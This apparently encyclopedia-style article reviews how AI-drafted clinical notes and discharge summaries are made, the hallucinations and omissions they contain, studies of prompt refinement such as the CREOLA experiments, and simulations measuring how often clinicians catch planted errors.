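# Clinician Review and Prompt Refinement as Oversight of AI-Generated Medical Documentation

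## How AI-drafted medical documents are made and checked

AI-drafted medical documents are clinical texts that a large language model drafts and a clinician then checks. A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, like the ones behind ChatGPT. The documents include visit notes, hospital discharge summaries, referral letters, and replies to messages that patients send through an online portal. Most AI-drafted visit notes come from ambient scribes, software that records a consultation, transcribes it, and uses a language model to draft the note.

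Health systems adopted these tools mainly to reduce paperwork. Electronic records made notes legible but left doctors with a lot of typing. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *For the record*, a review of 57 studies, that earlier research links documentation to heavier workloads, burnout and worse patient outcomes, and that typing during a visit reduces eye contact. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 73% of the US physicians who answered a question on wellbeing and burnout picked reduced administrative work as one way AI could affect them.

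### From recording to signed note

To illustrate the steps, take an invented consultation in which a 61-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis sees her doctor about a right knee that has hurt for three weeks. She takes 10 mg of methotrexate once a week, which suppresses her immune system. In passing, she mentions a dry cough that started two weeks ago. The doctor examines the knee, says aloud that it is mildly swollen, suspects an arthritis flare, orders blood tests and asks her to come back in two weeks.

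A microphone captures all this, and speech recognition software converts the recording into a transcript that marks who spoke. Errors can first arise here, and researchers usually measure them by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words relative to a correct transcript. Professional human transcribers score around 6%. A system with a low average error rate can still make a dangerous mistake. O'Kane and colleagues describe a test on narrated orthodontic records in which one system changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Systems also tend to miss or mistranscribe an "mm-hm" that means yes, and they make more errors in noisy rooms, when several people are speaking, and when people are not native English speakers.

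Transcripts leave out anything that isn't said aloud. *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences*, by researchers at the University of Edinburgh, lists facial expressions, gestures and emotional state among the things that scribes can miss. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at the US health system Kaiser Permanente, similarly told reporters in a story carried by HealthDay (2026) that how manic patients speak matters more than what they say, and that the software handles this poorly.

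Next, the scribe software passes the transcript to the language model with a prompt, which contains written instructions on which headings to use, how long the note should be, and what to leave out. Some products add material from the patient's existing record. The draft took about a minute for a 15-minute visit in one comparison that O'Kane and colleagues cite. This step is harder to get right than transcription because a good note includes only what matters, and that requires judgment. Products differ in what they select. When researchers ran several on the same encounter, only 35.8% of the statements were consistent between them.

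The doctor then reads, edits and approves the draft, and the text enters the electronic record directly or by copy and paste. What happens to the recording and transcript depends on the product. O'Kane and colleagues favour deleting them automatically where appropriate, which protects privacy but leaves nothing to check the note against later.

For a discharge summary, the model works from what staff wrote in the chart during the stay, such as admission notes, daily progress notes, test results and medication lists, rather than from a recording. The chart is long, has many authors and may contradict itself, and a mistake in an old note can pass into the summary, where it looks as well supported as everything around it. The doctor who signs may not have been there for half of the events, so checking the summary means opening the chart rather than recalling a conversation.

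To draft a reply to a patient's message, the model uses the message and often part of the patient's chart. The reply is short, but it goes to the patient, who is poorly equipped to spot an error and may act on it the same day.

Drafting portal messages and discharge summaries depends on access to the patient's record, which may explain why most hospitals that use AI for these tasks rely solely on the company that makes their electronic record. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that this was true of 77% of the hospitals that generate portal messages with AI and 67% of those that generate discharge summaries.

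### Hallucinations, omissions and major errors

Suppose that the model returns this draft for the woman with the painful knee:

> Reason for visit: right knee pain for three weeks.  
> History: rheumatoid arthritis. No family history of joint disease.  
> Medication: methotrexate 10 mg once daily.  
> Examination: right knee mildly swollen.  
> Assessment: probable flare of rheumatoid arthritis.  
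> Plan: blood tests; review in two weeks.

It reads well, and it contains three errors.

The line on family history is a hallucination, a statement the source does not support. Nobody asked about her relatives. The statement might be true, but the doctor has no grounds for it, and the next reader will assume somebody checked it.

The cough is an omission, meaning clinically relevant information in the source that the draft leaves out. Methotrexate can in rare cases inflame the lungs, so anyone treating her would want to know about a new cough.

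If a patient takes a drug once a week and the draft says "once daily", that is a major error, meaning one that could change diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrects it. Following the draft would give her seven times the intended dose, which can be fatal.

One error can carry two labels, because "major" describes how harmful an error is, while "hallucination" and "omission" describe how a draft departs from its source. The wrong frequency is also a hallucination by the definition above, since nothing in the recording supports it. A strict grader might well call the omission of the cough major too.

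Without the account of the consultation, a pharmacist reading the six lines would still query daily methotrexate immediately, and the doctor might wonder whether the family history was discussed. But the missing cough leaves no trace, not even an empty heading, so the note looks the same as one for a patient without a cough. Only a reader who checks the recording or transcript, or remembers the conversation, can find the omission. O'Kane and colleagues give the same reason for thinking omissions especially hard to catch, and report that omissions made up most of the errors in the research they reviewed.

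A doctor who signs twenty drafts at the end of the day is relying on memory, which is an unreliable substitute for the source. According to the University of Edinburgh team, clinicians who use scribes have reported not recognising their own notes or not remembering the patient at the next visit.

### Where people intervene

People can act on these errors at several points, and the points differ in how far a correction travels.

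The developer's loop comes first. The company generates a test draft from each of a set of real or acted consultations. Clinicians compare the drafts with the transcripts and label every hallucination and omission, usually grading its severity. The developer then changes the prompt. In the knee example, that could mean adding an instruction to copy doses and frequencies exactly as spoken, or splitting the work into two calls to the model, one to extract the facts and another to write them up. The developer generates new drafts from the same consultations and clinicians label those too, because a change that fixes one error can easily cause another. For example, a model told to keep notes short may start leaving out symptoms such as a cough. This process is called prompt refinement, and the CREOLA experiments of 2025 are a published example.

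A correction to the prompt changes every later draft for every customer, but it cannot fix every error. If speech recognition has already turned "weekly" into "daily", an instruction to copy doses faithfully will not restore the correct word.

Companies can also learn from drafts in use. According to HealthDay, the US scribe company Abridge says it tests each new version against earlier ones, then monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and written comments. The edits are useful evidence, but they record only the errors that somebody noticed. If a doctor doesn't notice that a draft left out a cough, they make no edit, and the draft looks successful to the company. Raj Ratwani, who studies how people interact with technology at the US hospital system MedStar Health, said in the same story that there is also no federal safeguard to vet scribe software.

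Clinics and individual users can add to the developer's settings by choosing templates and, in some products, writing their own instructions. In a panel discussion covered in TechTarget's *How health systems are winning over late adopters of AI scribes*, Michael Attilio, the chief medical information officer of Rome Health in New York State, said that his organisation's previous scribe offered only toggles, such as paragraphs or bullets, while its current one, Heidi, accepts any instructions the clinic writes. He drafts some of the prompts himself for colleagues who are slow to adopt the tool.

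A clinic that writes its own template is also refining prompts, though only for itself, and this may be quite common. In a survey, 29% of US hospitals that use generative AI reported using self-developed tools. Richwine and colleagues suspect that hospitals' self-developed AI is mostly commercial models that the hospitals have adapted, for instance through prompts. A clinic can fix a local annoyance in an afternoon by writing its own template, but it may not then check fifty drafts against their transcripts to see what else has changed.

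Sign-off review is the last check. A clinician reads and edits one draft before it enters the record or goes to the patient. This review can catch errors from any earlier stage, including a misheard dose. It corrects only that draft, so if the same error appears in the next one, someone has to catch it again. O'Kane and colleagues suggest a checklist for dentists that covers diagnosis, medication, units, left and right, consent, and advice on when to come back.

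*Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of UK general practitioners (GPs) in which 41% of scribe users said they correct nearly all their generated notes, while 16% said they correct a tenth or fewer. The difference may come partly from the products or the patients, and partly from how closely GPs read the notes.

Clinicians remain responsible for the final record, however it was produced. In June 2025, NHS England wrote to GPs that liability for AI scribes lies with the individual user or the practice (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026, *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*). O'Kane and colleagues worry that clinicians could become "liability sinks", people who absorb the blame for a system's failures. Physicians seem to share this worry. When the American Medical Association asked them which regulatory step would most increase their trust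 in AI, they ranked clear liability frameworks first.

### How widely clinicians use these tools

Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of 2,203 US hospitals surveyed between April and October 2025 used generative AI, up from 32% in the 2024 survey. Ambient documentation was the most common use (73%), followed by portal messages (42%) and discharge summaries (34%).

A hospital counts as a user in that survey even if only one department has switched the tool on, so surveys of individual doctors give lower numbers. In January and February 2026, the American Medical Association found 28% of physicians using AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes, 30% for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 19% for draft replies to portal messages, up from 9% in 2024. Doximity, an online network for doctors, put use of voice-based documentation tools at 29% in January 2026, up from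 20% the previous April. Use may be higher in primary care. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports a West Health-Gallup survey in which half of primary care doctors had used AI to write clinical notes.

The British figures are less certain. Blease and colleagues found that 14% of 1,003 GPs were using scribes in August 2025. Derksen and colleagues found that 40% of 598 GPs were using them and another 23% had tried one and stopped. Neither sample is representative, and the second had a considerably higher proportion of men than the GP workforce in England, so the difference between the two results is a poor measure of growth. Current users in the second survey turned the scribe on for 60% of their consultations on average, and over a quarter of those who described their use also had it draft letters, referrals or messages.

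Abridge supports more than 100 million clinical conversations a year, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*. If each conversation produced one note and a major error survived in one note in a thousand, Abridge alone would account for 100,000 faulty records a year.

### What has to be measured

To judge whether review works, researchers need to measure three things. The first is the number of errors per draft, found by comparing the draft with its source and graded by severity. The second is the catch rate, the share of those errors that reviewers correct before they sign. The third is how long each review takes.

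The first two together give the residual errors, the ones still in the document after sign-off:

residual errors per document = errors per draft × (1 − catch rate)

In a hypothetical case where drafts contain two errors on average and reviewers catch half, one error per document remains. A better prompt that halves the errors in drafts would leave half an error per document if reviewers stayed as alert as before. But O'Kane and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and expect it to grow as drafts become more fluent. If reviewers caught only 20% of errors because the drafts looked cleaner, 0.8 errors per document would remain, and most of the gain from the better prompt would be lost.

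Reviewers can raise the catch rate only so far because their time is limited. About two-thirds of the scribe users whom Blease and colleagues surveyed see 26 or more patients a day. Reading 26 drafts at two minutes each would take 52 minutes, which must be subtracted from the time the scribe saved on typing.

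## Experiments that refine prompts using clinicians' error labels

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how, over 18 experiments, doctors labelled the errors in visit notes and the team used those labels to decide what to change in the prompt. Their labelling software is called CREOLA, short for Clinical Review of LLMs and AI. All of them worked for Tortus AI, which sells an ambient scribe, and they first tested the prompts already in its product.

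### How the CREOLA experiments worked

Each experiment used 25 transcripts, mostly of mock primary care consultations from a public dataset called PriMock. GPT-4 wrote a note from each transcript. The team set the model's temperature to 0, which makes it choose the most probable next word almost every time, so two runs of the same prompt give nearly identical notes. Without that setting, a better score might only reflect random variation between runs.

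Two of the team's 50 recruited doctors then checked each note against its transcript. They went through the note sentence by sentence to label hallucinations, then through the transcript in the same way to label omissions. For each sentence, the software highlighted the closest match in the other document. The doctors marked each error as major or minor, and a senior clinician with over 20 years' experience settled disagreements.

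A September 2024 preprint by Asgari and colleagues gives examples of the errors. One note said "No other significant symptoms" although the patient had reported tiredness and feeling hot, and the doctors marked the statement as a major hallucination. Another note recorded an urgent referral to the emergency department that nobody had made. The major omissions included a chest pain patient's two-pack-a-day smoking habit and a doctor's advice to call back immediately if a pregnancy test was positive.

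The grading could be hard to predict. Clinicians labeled an invented treatment plan of rest and Advil a minor error, but labeled the omission of a patient's lack of allergies a major one. Another group of doctors might have reversed those labels. Senior clinicians who worked for Tortus made the final decisions about which errors counted and how serious they were.

The team reused the same transcripts in each round and aimed to change only one thing at a time, so that they could trace any difference in errors to that change.

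### Errors per note

Asgari and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, but the two rates have different denominators. The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, and they found that 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts contained information wrongly left out of the notes. Many transcript sentences are greetings, small talk or "okay", which don't belong in a note, so 3.45% understates the share of relevant information that was omitted.

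It's easier to see what a reviewer would face after dividing by the 450 notes:

| | Total | Per note | Major | Major per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 | 0.42 | 84 (44%) | 0.19 |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 3.80 | 286 (16.7%) | 0.64 |

That makes about 0.8 major errors per note. Omissions made up 77% of these because they were so much more common than hallucinations. As Asgari and colleagues emphasise, though, a hallucination was much more likely than an omission to be major.

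The largest group of hallucinations (43%) were fabrications, meaning statements with no basis in the conversation. About 30% were negations, meaning statements that negated something the patient or doctor had said. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note that colleagues are most likely to act on.

These totals aren't the error rate of a finished scribe, because they pool good prompts with bad ones that the company abandoned. One failed experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The 450 notes also include 25 that clinicians wrote, 25 from an experiment that started with deliberately bad notes, and 25 from a different dataset.

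### What the prompt changes did

The individual experiments are more informative than the totals. Each row below covers 25 notes.

| Experiment | What the model had to do | Hallucinations | Omissions | Major omissions | All errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fill in a simple template | 9 | 138 | 24 | 5.9 |
| 8 | Fill in a more detailed template, with a longer list of style rules | 8 | 84 | 10 | 3.7 |
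| 5 | Extract facts, then write the note from them | 54 | 235 | 47 | 11.6 |
| 6 | Fill in fields for a records system | 4 | 191 | 61 | 7.8 |
| 11 | Fill in the same kind of fields, with style rules and fixed headings | 3 | 54 | 0 | 2.3 |

The prompt in Experiment 3 described the model as a highly accurate assistant, warned that every decision was "life or death", and supplied a list of headings and three brief style preferences, including to be "ultra concise". By Experiment 8, the warning was gone and the prompt specified a SOAP note, a standard format with four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the doctor finds), assessment and plan. It explained what belonged under each heading and required a dose, frequency and reason for every drug. It also instructed the model to include all important negative findings, always state whether the patient had allergies, preserve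 any quantities, and write "unknown" when the transcript didn't give the status of a problem.

In the preprint, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and minor omissions from 114 to 74. Major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1, but minor ones rose from 5 to 7, so total hallucinations fell only from 9 to 8.

Asgari and colleagues credit the structured prompt, the style rules and the "unknown" option. Any of these could have helped, but the team changed the model's role, the template and the style rules between Experiments 3 and 8, so the comparison can't show which change mattered. Some of the new instructions also conflict, such as to be "ultra-concise" and, two lines later, "highly detailed".

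Experiments 6, 9, 10 and 11 used a different output format, JSON, which is text with labelled fields that software can read. The team chose it because some electronic records store a consultation as separate fields for each problem. The first version of this prompt produced notes with 61 major omissions. For Experiment 9, the team added style rules like those in Experiment 8. The prompts printed for Experiments 9 and 10 are nearly identical, so whatever changed between those two runs was probably not the prompt's wording. Experiment 11 limited the output to four headings and told the model to look for "key clinical problems (the presenting complaint or complaints)" instead of just "key problems". By Experiment 11, major omissions had fallen to zero and minor ones from 130 to 54.

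This is the best result in the study, but the last change is a bit worrying. An instruction to stick to the presenting complaint could easily make the model omit a detail like the cough that the woman with the painful knee mentioned in passing. The 25 acted consultations may not have contained many such asides.

Splitting the work into two calls to the model made the notes worse. In Experiment 5, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript, then wrote the note from that list. Compared with Experiment 3, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, and the team dropped the approach. This is probably because facts lose their context when the model extracts them from a conversation. For example, "two weeks" might be how long a cough has lasted or when the patient should come back, and the second call doesn't include the transcript that would show which.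 The second call also can't recover anything that the first one left out.

Experiment 16 was another setback. A new method for filling in custom templates gave more major hallucinations and more minor omissions than Experiment 8.

The team also tried having the model check its own work, a technique that later tests of automatic checkers examine more fully. In Experiment 14, they used the prompt from Experiment 11 and added a second call to review and refine the note. In Experiment 15, they gave the reviewing step a note full of hallucinations and omissions to see how many it would repair. The paper's main text gives no error counts for either experiment, so it doesn't show whether revision helps.

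For Experiment 17, some of the company's clinicians wrote notes from the transcripts, and the doctors labelled those notes in the same way. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions, which were the more common type of error. This result is more mixed than the claim in the paper's abstract that refinement brought major errors below the rates previously reported for human note-taking. That claim relies on an earlier study, which found one error and four omissions per human-written note. The notes in Experiment 11 had lower rates, with 0.12 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions each, but the in-house comparison is fairer because the two studies had different people counting errors under different rules.

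### What 25 notes can and can't show

Some of these differences are too large to be luck, and others are well within the range of chance.

Major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1, which Asgari and colleagues describe as a 75% reduction. If the two prompts were equally good, each of the five hallucinations would have been equally likely to occur under either prompt, and a split of four to one or more uneven would occur 37.5% of the time (a two-sided p-value of about 0.38). The result therefore does not justify expecting a 75% reduction in another set of notes.

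The same calculation for major omissions, which fell from 24 to 10, gives a p-value of about 0.02. This is decent evidence, but weaker than it looks, because one badly written note can contain several omissions. The rise from 4 to 25 major hallucinations in Experiment 5 would happen by chance about once in 10,000 times. The fall from 61 major omissions to none is clearly real, even without a calculation.

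The experiments give good evidence that wording and structure affect how much a note leaves out, and that a bad workflow can cause hallucinations, but little evidence that better wording reduces hallucinations. Hallucinations fell from 9 to 8 in one series and from 4 to 3 in the other. Experiment 8 produced slightly more hallucinations than the original product prompt in Experiment 1, though most of the new ones were minor.

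The Experiment 11 prompt produced no major omissions in 25 notes, but that sample is also too small to rule out a true rate of around 11%. At that rate, there would still be about a 5% chance of drawing 25 notes without a major omission (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05). A GP who sees 26 patients a day would then sign nearly three notes with major omissions daily if the review caught none of them. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the team would have needed about 300 notes in a row with no major omission.

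The team scored each error's risk from 1 to 5 by combining its likelihood with the harm it could do, an approach borrowed from the rules for medical devices. An error that could kill one patient scores 2 if its likelihood is "very low", which they define as under 1%, and 3 if its likelihood is "low". A sample of 25 notes is too small to show that an error's likelihood is "very low", because one error in 25 notes is already 4%, and finding none is compatible with a true rate of 11%.

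#### Overfitting to the test transcripts

Developers who adjust a prompt to fix the errors in a set of transcripts, then test it on the same transcripts, also risk overfitting, which means the prompt may suit those consultations but do less well on others. For example, if the model keeps missing one acted patient's allergy, a rule about allergies will improve the score, but the next hundred real patients may have problems that no rule mentions.

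Even without any adjustment, choosing the best-scoring prompt from many makes it look better than it is. If ten equally good prompts each averaged three major hallucinations per 25 notes, there would be about an 89% chance that at least one would produce only 0 or 1 in a 25-note test through luck alone.

The usual remedy is to hold some transcripts back during development and test the final prompt on them once. PriMock has 57 consultations, so 32 were left over, but Asgari and colleagues report no such test. They used a second public dataset, ACI-Bench, in Experiment 18, but they give no error counts for it in the main text.

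The notes were also easier to get right than notes in a clinic would be, because the patients were actors and the experiments began with finished transcripts, which left out speech recognition errors.

#### What the labelling costs

The team paid each doctor £5 per note. With two doctors per note, that comes to £250 per experiment and about £4,500 for all 18, excluding the time of the senior clinicians who settled disagreements. At the same rate, a sample of 300 notes would cost £3,000.

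£3,000 is not much for a company with customers across a health service to spend testing a prompt that will shape millions of notes, but it would have to spend that again on every version it seriously considered. The rate is also low for the work. An average consultation had 110 transcript sentences and 29 note sentences, and checking them in both directions could easily take ten minutes, which works out at £30 an hour. Asgari and colleagues call human labelling "expensive and unsustainable" at scale, and expect language models to do the first pass while clinicians inspect a sample.

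A small clinic that writes its own template has no such budget. If two of its doctors each spent ten minutes on each of 25 notes, the review would take more than eight hours combined, and they still couldn't tell a good template from one that causes a major error in one in ten notes.

### Prompts for discharge summaries

Several teams have worked on discharge summaries, trying to improve the prompt, the material that goes into it, or both.

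#### Summarising each note first

Klang, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Summarize-then-Prompt*, compared two ways of giving a chart to a model. In the first, they joined all the clinical notes and asked the model for a summary. In the second, the model summarised each note separately, and they joined those summaries before asking for the final text. They tried both methods on 50 hospital stays, and three senior physicians rated the results out of 5.

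The extra step raised the average score for completeness from 4.01 to 4.28 and for correctness from 4.17 to 4.37. Both increases were statistically significant but small. Conciseness did not change significantly.

This result differs from Experiment 5 of the CREOLA study, where an extra step before writing made the output much worse, but the two used very different inputs. A ten-minute consultation fits into a single prompt, so breaking it up gains little and makes the conversation harder to follow. A hospital chart may contain dozens of notes that repeat one another, and condensing each one makes the important parts easier to find. A progress note also makes sense by itself, unlike many isolated facts from a conversation.

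That explanation is plausible but untested. Ratings out of 5 also can't be converted into errors per document, because a summary with one wrong dose might still get a 4.

#### Highlighting the source

Dehkordi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Models' Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes*, changed the input and kept the prompt almost the same. They highlighted the important details in blue in 15 discharge notes from cardiac intensive care units before asking GPT-4o for a summary. Software, rather than a clinician, chose what to highlight for each patient, using a list of cardiology terms that the team had built with machine learning.

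The summaries of highlighted notes contained 96% of the important details on average, compared with 88% for the same notes without highlights. Information also appeared under the wrong heading less often (2 times instead of 8). But the number of false statements hardly differed (2 and 3). The team calculated that they would have needed to check around 78,000 pieces of information to confirm a difference that small, and they had checked 1,665.

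A doctoral student in computer science did the counting, supervised by an experienced researcher in medical informatics, so these aren't clinicians' labels. However, the team's method of developing the prompt is worth copying. They refined it on one note, tried it on three more, and excluded all four from the evaluation. "Give me a summary of this note" produced a summary longer than the note, so they added "short" to the prompt, and later "structured".

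The paper also describes ImpressionGPT, an earlier system that automates part of the loop. It writes the conclusion of a radiology report, and builds and revises its own prompts over several rounds. This kind of automation would make it easy to try hundreds of prompts, which makes held-out cases even more important, because some of those prompts will score very well on 25 notes by chance.

#### Three rounds at an NHS trust

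Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) did hold cases back in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*. The team at Imperial College Healthcare, which runs five hospitals in London, used the real records of 52 patients, 43 to develop the prompt and nine for a final test. Four junior doctors who helped design the prompt read each summary from GPT-4 and judged whether they would sign their name to it.

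The doctors refused to sign 47% of the summaries after the first round and 18% after the second. The prompt alone may not explain this drop, because two other things changed with it. The team added a new answer for the second round, "yes, with minor changes", which the doctors could choose for summaries they might otherwise have rejected. The share they would sign as written barely changed, from 53% to 54%. The team also removed some documents from the input, including many nursing notes, because they contributed little to a summary.

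Among the other measures, the share of summaries that the doctors found clear rose from 44% to 79%, but the share whose plan they rated as accurate fell from 92% to 74%. The answer options for the question about the plan also changed, so this fall is hard to interpret too. If the fall is real, the gain in clarity would not make up for it, and a team that looked only at the overall rating could miss the problem.

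On the nine held-out cases, the doctors would have signed three summaries as written and five with minor changes, and they rejected one. With so few cases, the true rejection rate could be from 2% to 43%. Only one doctor rated each summary, so it is unknown how often a second doctor would have disagreed.

Some of the remaining problems could not be fixed by any prompt. For three of the nine held-out cases, the doctors said they would have had to ask the treating team for information that wasn't in the notes. Hospital staff often don't record that a task is finished, and they may not write down advice they received by phone, so the model has to guess what still needs doing.

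The doctors had to read the chart notes as well as the summary, and each evaluation took about ten minutes. This gives a rough idea of how long a proper check at sign-off would take.

#### Starting from what clinicians want

In *Tailoring Discharge Summaries to Health Care Providers' Needs*, Deschepper and colleagues (2026) at Ghent University Hospital in Belgium began by asking the readers of discharge letters what a good summary would look like, whereas the teams above all wrote a prompt first and then looked for faults. In a workshop, 26 clinicians came up with 170 ideas, which the team turned into a questionnaire of 110 questions. Every possible answer had a matching line of prompt text. When 33 clinicians filled in the questionnaire, a program assembled a personal prompt for each of them and a general one from the most popular answers. GPs tended to want more on medication and follow-up,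 while specialists asked for more on the admission and examinations.

That paper covers only the design. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper and colleagues, 2026), the same group then tested a shared prompt from the questionnaire. GPT-4o summarised 30 discharge letters, which a physician had altered to protect the patients' identities, and 31 clinicians checked every summary against its letter.

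About 78% of the answers on content were positive. Missing information was the most common fault, at 16%, followed by irrelevant details at 5% and hallucinations at 3%. Medication had the worst results, with 68% of answers positive and 8% reporting a hallucination. Most of these reported hallucinations concerned whether a drug was new, stopped or unchanged, and some were debatable. In one letter, the model called vitamin D "unchanged" when it was on the admission list but missing from the discharge list, and some clinicians counted that as a hallucination.

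The median agreement between pairs of clinicians was only 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of the problem was the prompt, which told the model to "show temporary medication" without explaining what that meant. The clinicians interpreted this instruction differently, so they disagreed about whether the model had followed it. A vague prompt therefore makes errors harder to count as well as harder to avoid. The team had also asked the clinicians to mark the exact words that were wrong, but many didn't follow the instructions, and the team couldn't use their explanations. Those explanations would have been more useful than the scores to developers deciding what to fix.

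The study has no comparison prompt, so it can't show whether asking clinicians what they want leads to fewer errors than having an engineer write the instructions. The group also hasn't tested the personal prompts, which are the closest thing in these experiments to the templates that individual doctors write for themselves.

### Newer models, and what to retest

The CREOLA experiments used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and the Imperial team used one from November 2023. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the error counts are weak evidence of how often current AI scribes make mistakes. The effects of particular instructions may not carry over either, because a reminder to list allergies, for example, helps only if the model would otherwise omit them.

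The choice of prompt may matter less with newer models. *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality* (2026), a preprint, compares three prompts for GPT-5.2 on 20 rehabilitation cases. One asked for the whole discharge report at once, another for one section at a time, and the last added a step to polish the writing. Two physicians, who didn't know who or what had written each report, rated all three kinds above human-written reports. The section-by-section prompt had the highest median score, but the differences between prompts weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

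The result is therefore hard to reconcile with the "high impact" in the title. But 20 cases are too few to show that the prompts were equally good. The physicians also rated structure, coherence, completeness and readability, and a fluent report with an invented finding could score well on all four.

When a supplier replaces a model, earlier test results for a prompt no longer apply, even if the prompt is unchanged. Carenzo and colleagues warn that hospitals will need version control and continued monitoring because the supplier decides when a commercial model changes. The standard content filter around GPT-4 also blocked some of their clinical notes as violent, so the team had to set up a different filter before the model could summarise those patients' records. A new filter could bring the problem back even if the model and prompt stayed the same.

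A sensible retest would begin by running the old transcripts through the old and new versions to see which errors have disappeared and which are new. Developers should count hallucinations and omissions separately, and major errors separately from minor ones, because a fall in one can hide a rise in another. They also need transcripts that nobody used while writing the prompt, and recordings from real clinics if they want to test how speech recognition errors affect the model's output. If they change the model and the prompt together, they should also test each change alone, or they won't know which one to undo.

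Clinicians don't necessarily have to label everything again. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) describes a way to measure, without human labels, how much the output changes. He had models answer fixed questions about hospital discharge summaries, such as whether a given item was present, absent or not documented, and changed only the prompt, the model or the set of permitted answers. A scribe company could do something similar with doses, allergies and follow-up dates, then send clinicians only the notes in which the two versions differ. This would save a lot of reading but miss any error that both versions make, so clinicians would still have to check some of the notes that look unchanged.

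## Simulations that test whether reviewers catch errors

Even the most successful prompt in the CREOLA experiments left 2.3 errors in the average note, so a lot depends on the clinician who reads and signs the draft. Measuring how many errors that clinician catches in a working clinic is difficult because somebody first has to find all the errors. If one draft in 100 contains a major error and reviewers catch about 30% of these errors, researchers would need around 80 major errors to estimate the catch rate to within ten percentage points. To find that many, they would have to check about 8,000 drafts against their sources.

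Planting errors in drafts takes much less work than finding errors that are already there. Researchers then know what is wrong with each draft and can check whether the errors remain after review.

A mistake in a reply to a patient reaches the patient directly. In 2024, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital system, published a simulation of AI-drafted replies to patients. According to TechTarget, they concluded that the drafts can lighten clinicians' workload, but only if a clinician reviews each reply before it goes out. Whether this review protects patients depends on how well clinicians do it.

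### Planted errors in replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, edited the replies as they saw fit, and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

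- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that blamed a stomach bug for a child's symptoms, which pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. Each error got past at least 13 of them, and only five picked up the ketoacidosis. One physician fixed all four drafts.

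These errors should have been easier to catch than most errors in a visit note. The physicians had the patient's message in front of them along with the draft, so they didn't have to remember a conversation or search a long chart to see that the child was in danger.

Seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited each faulty draft and still left the error in. A doctor might add a friendly opening line or shorten a paragraph without questioning the diagnosis, so edits are weak evidence that someone checked the facts.

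In a survey after the exercise, 95% of the physicians still called the drafts helpful, 90% trustworthy, 75% safe to use and 70% accurate. These ratings help predict whether physicians would keep using the tool, but they are weak evidence of safety because physicians can't report errors they didn't notice.

The one-third catch rate is a rough estimate. If seven of 20 physicians catch an error, the true share among similar physicians could be from 15% to 59%. Four errors are also too few to represent everything that can go wrong in a reply, and a different four could have produced a much higher or lower rate.

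The simulation also differed from ordinary work in ways that could have made physicians either more or less likely to miss errors. The patients were fictitious, so the physicians had no history with them, whereas a family doctor who knows that a child has diabetes might think of ketoacidosis immediately. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study, which may have made them more careful than they would be with the last ten messages of the day. Every physician worked from drafts, so there is also no way to tell how many would have overlooked the blood clot when writing the reply themselves.

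### Residents who edited hospital summaries

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human drafts of the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that tells what happened during the stay. For each of 100 stays at NYU Langone Health in New York, the study paired the text that the patient's own physicians had written with one generated by a tool built into the electronic record.

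Ten residents, doctors still in specialist training, edited the texts. They had ten minutes to read a patient's chart and then three minutes to improve each version. They aimed to make each text complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations, the team's word for hallucinations and other erroneous entries. The residents didn't know who or what had written each version. Eight attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents, then compared the edited versions, also without knowing their origin.

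The residents changed 31.5% of the average AI text and 44.8% of the average physician text. Small and colleagues also say that the residents made over 20% fewer edits to the AI texts in total, but this difference, measured in characters changed, was not statistically significant (p = 0.63). The AI texts were longer to begin with, so a similar amount of editing made up a smaller share of them.

The attending physicians found the edited AI versions more complete. On confabulations, they saw no difference in 129 of 200 comparisons, preferred the physician version in 52, and the AI version in 19. In 43 of those 52, they considered the physician version only slightly better. They attributed many of the confabulations to awkward language and events in the wrong order.

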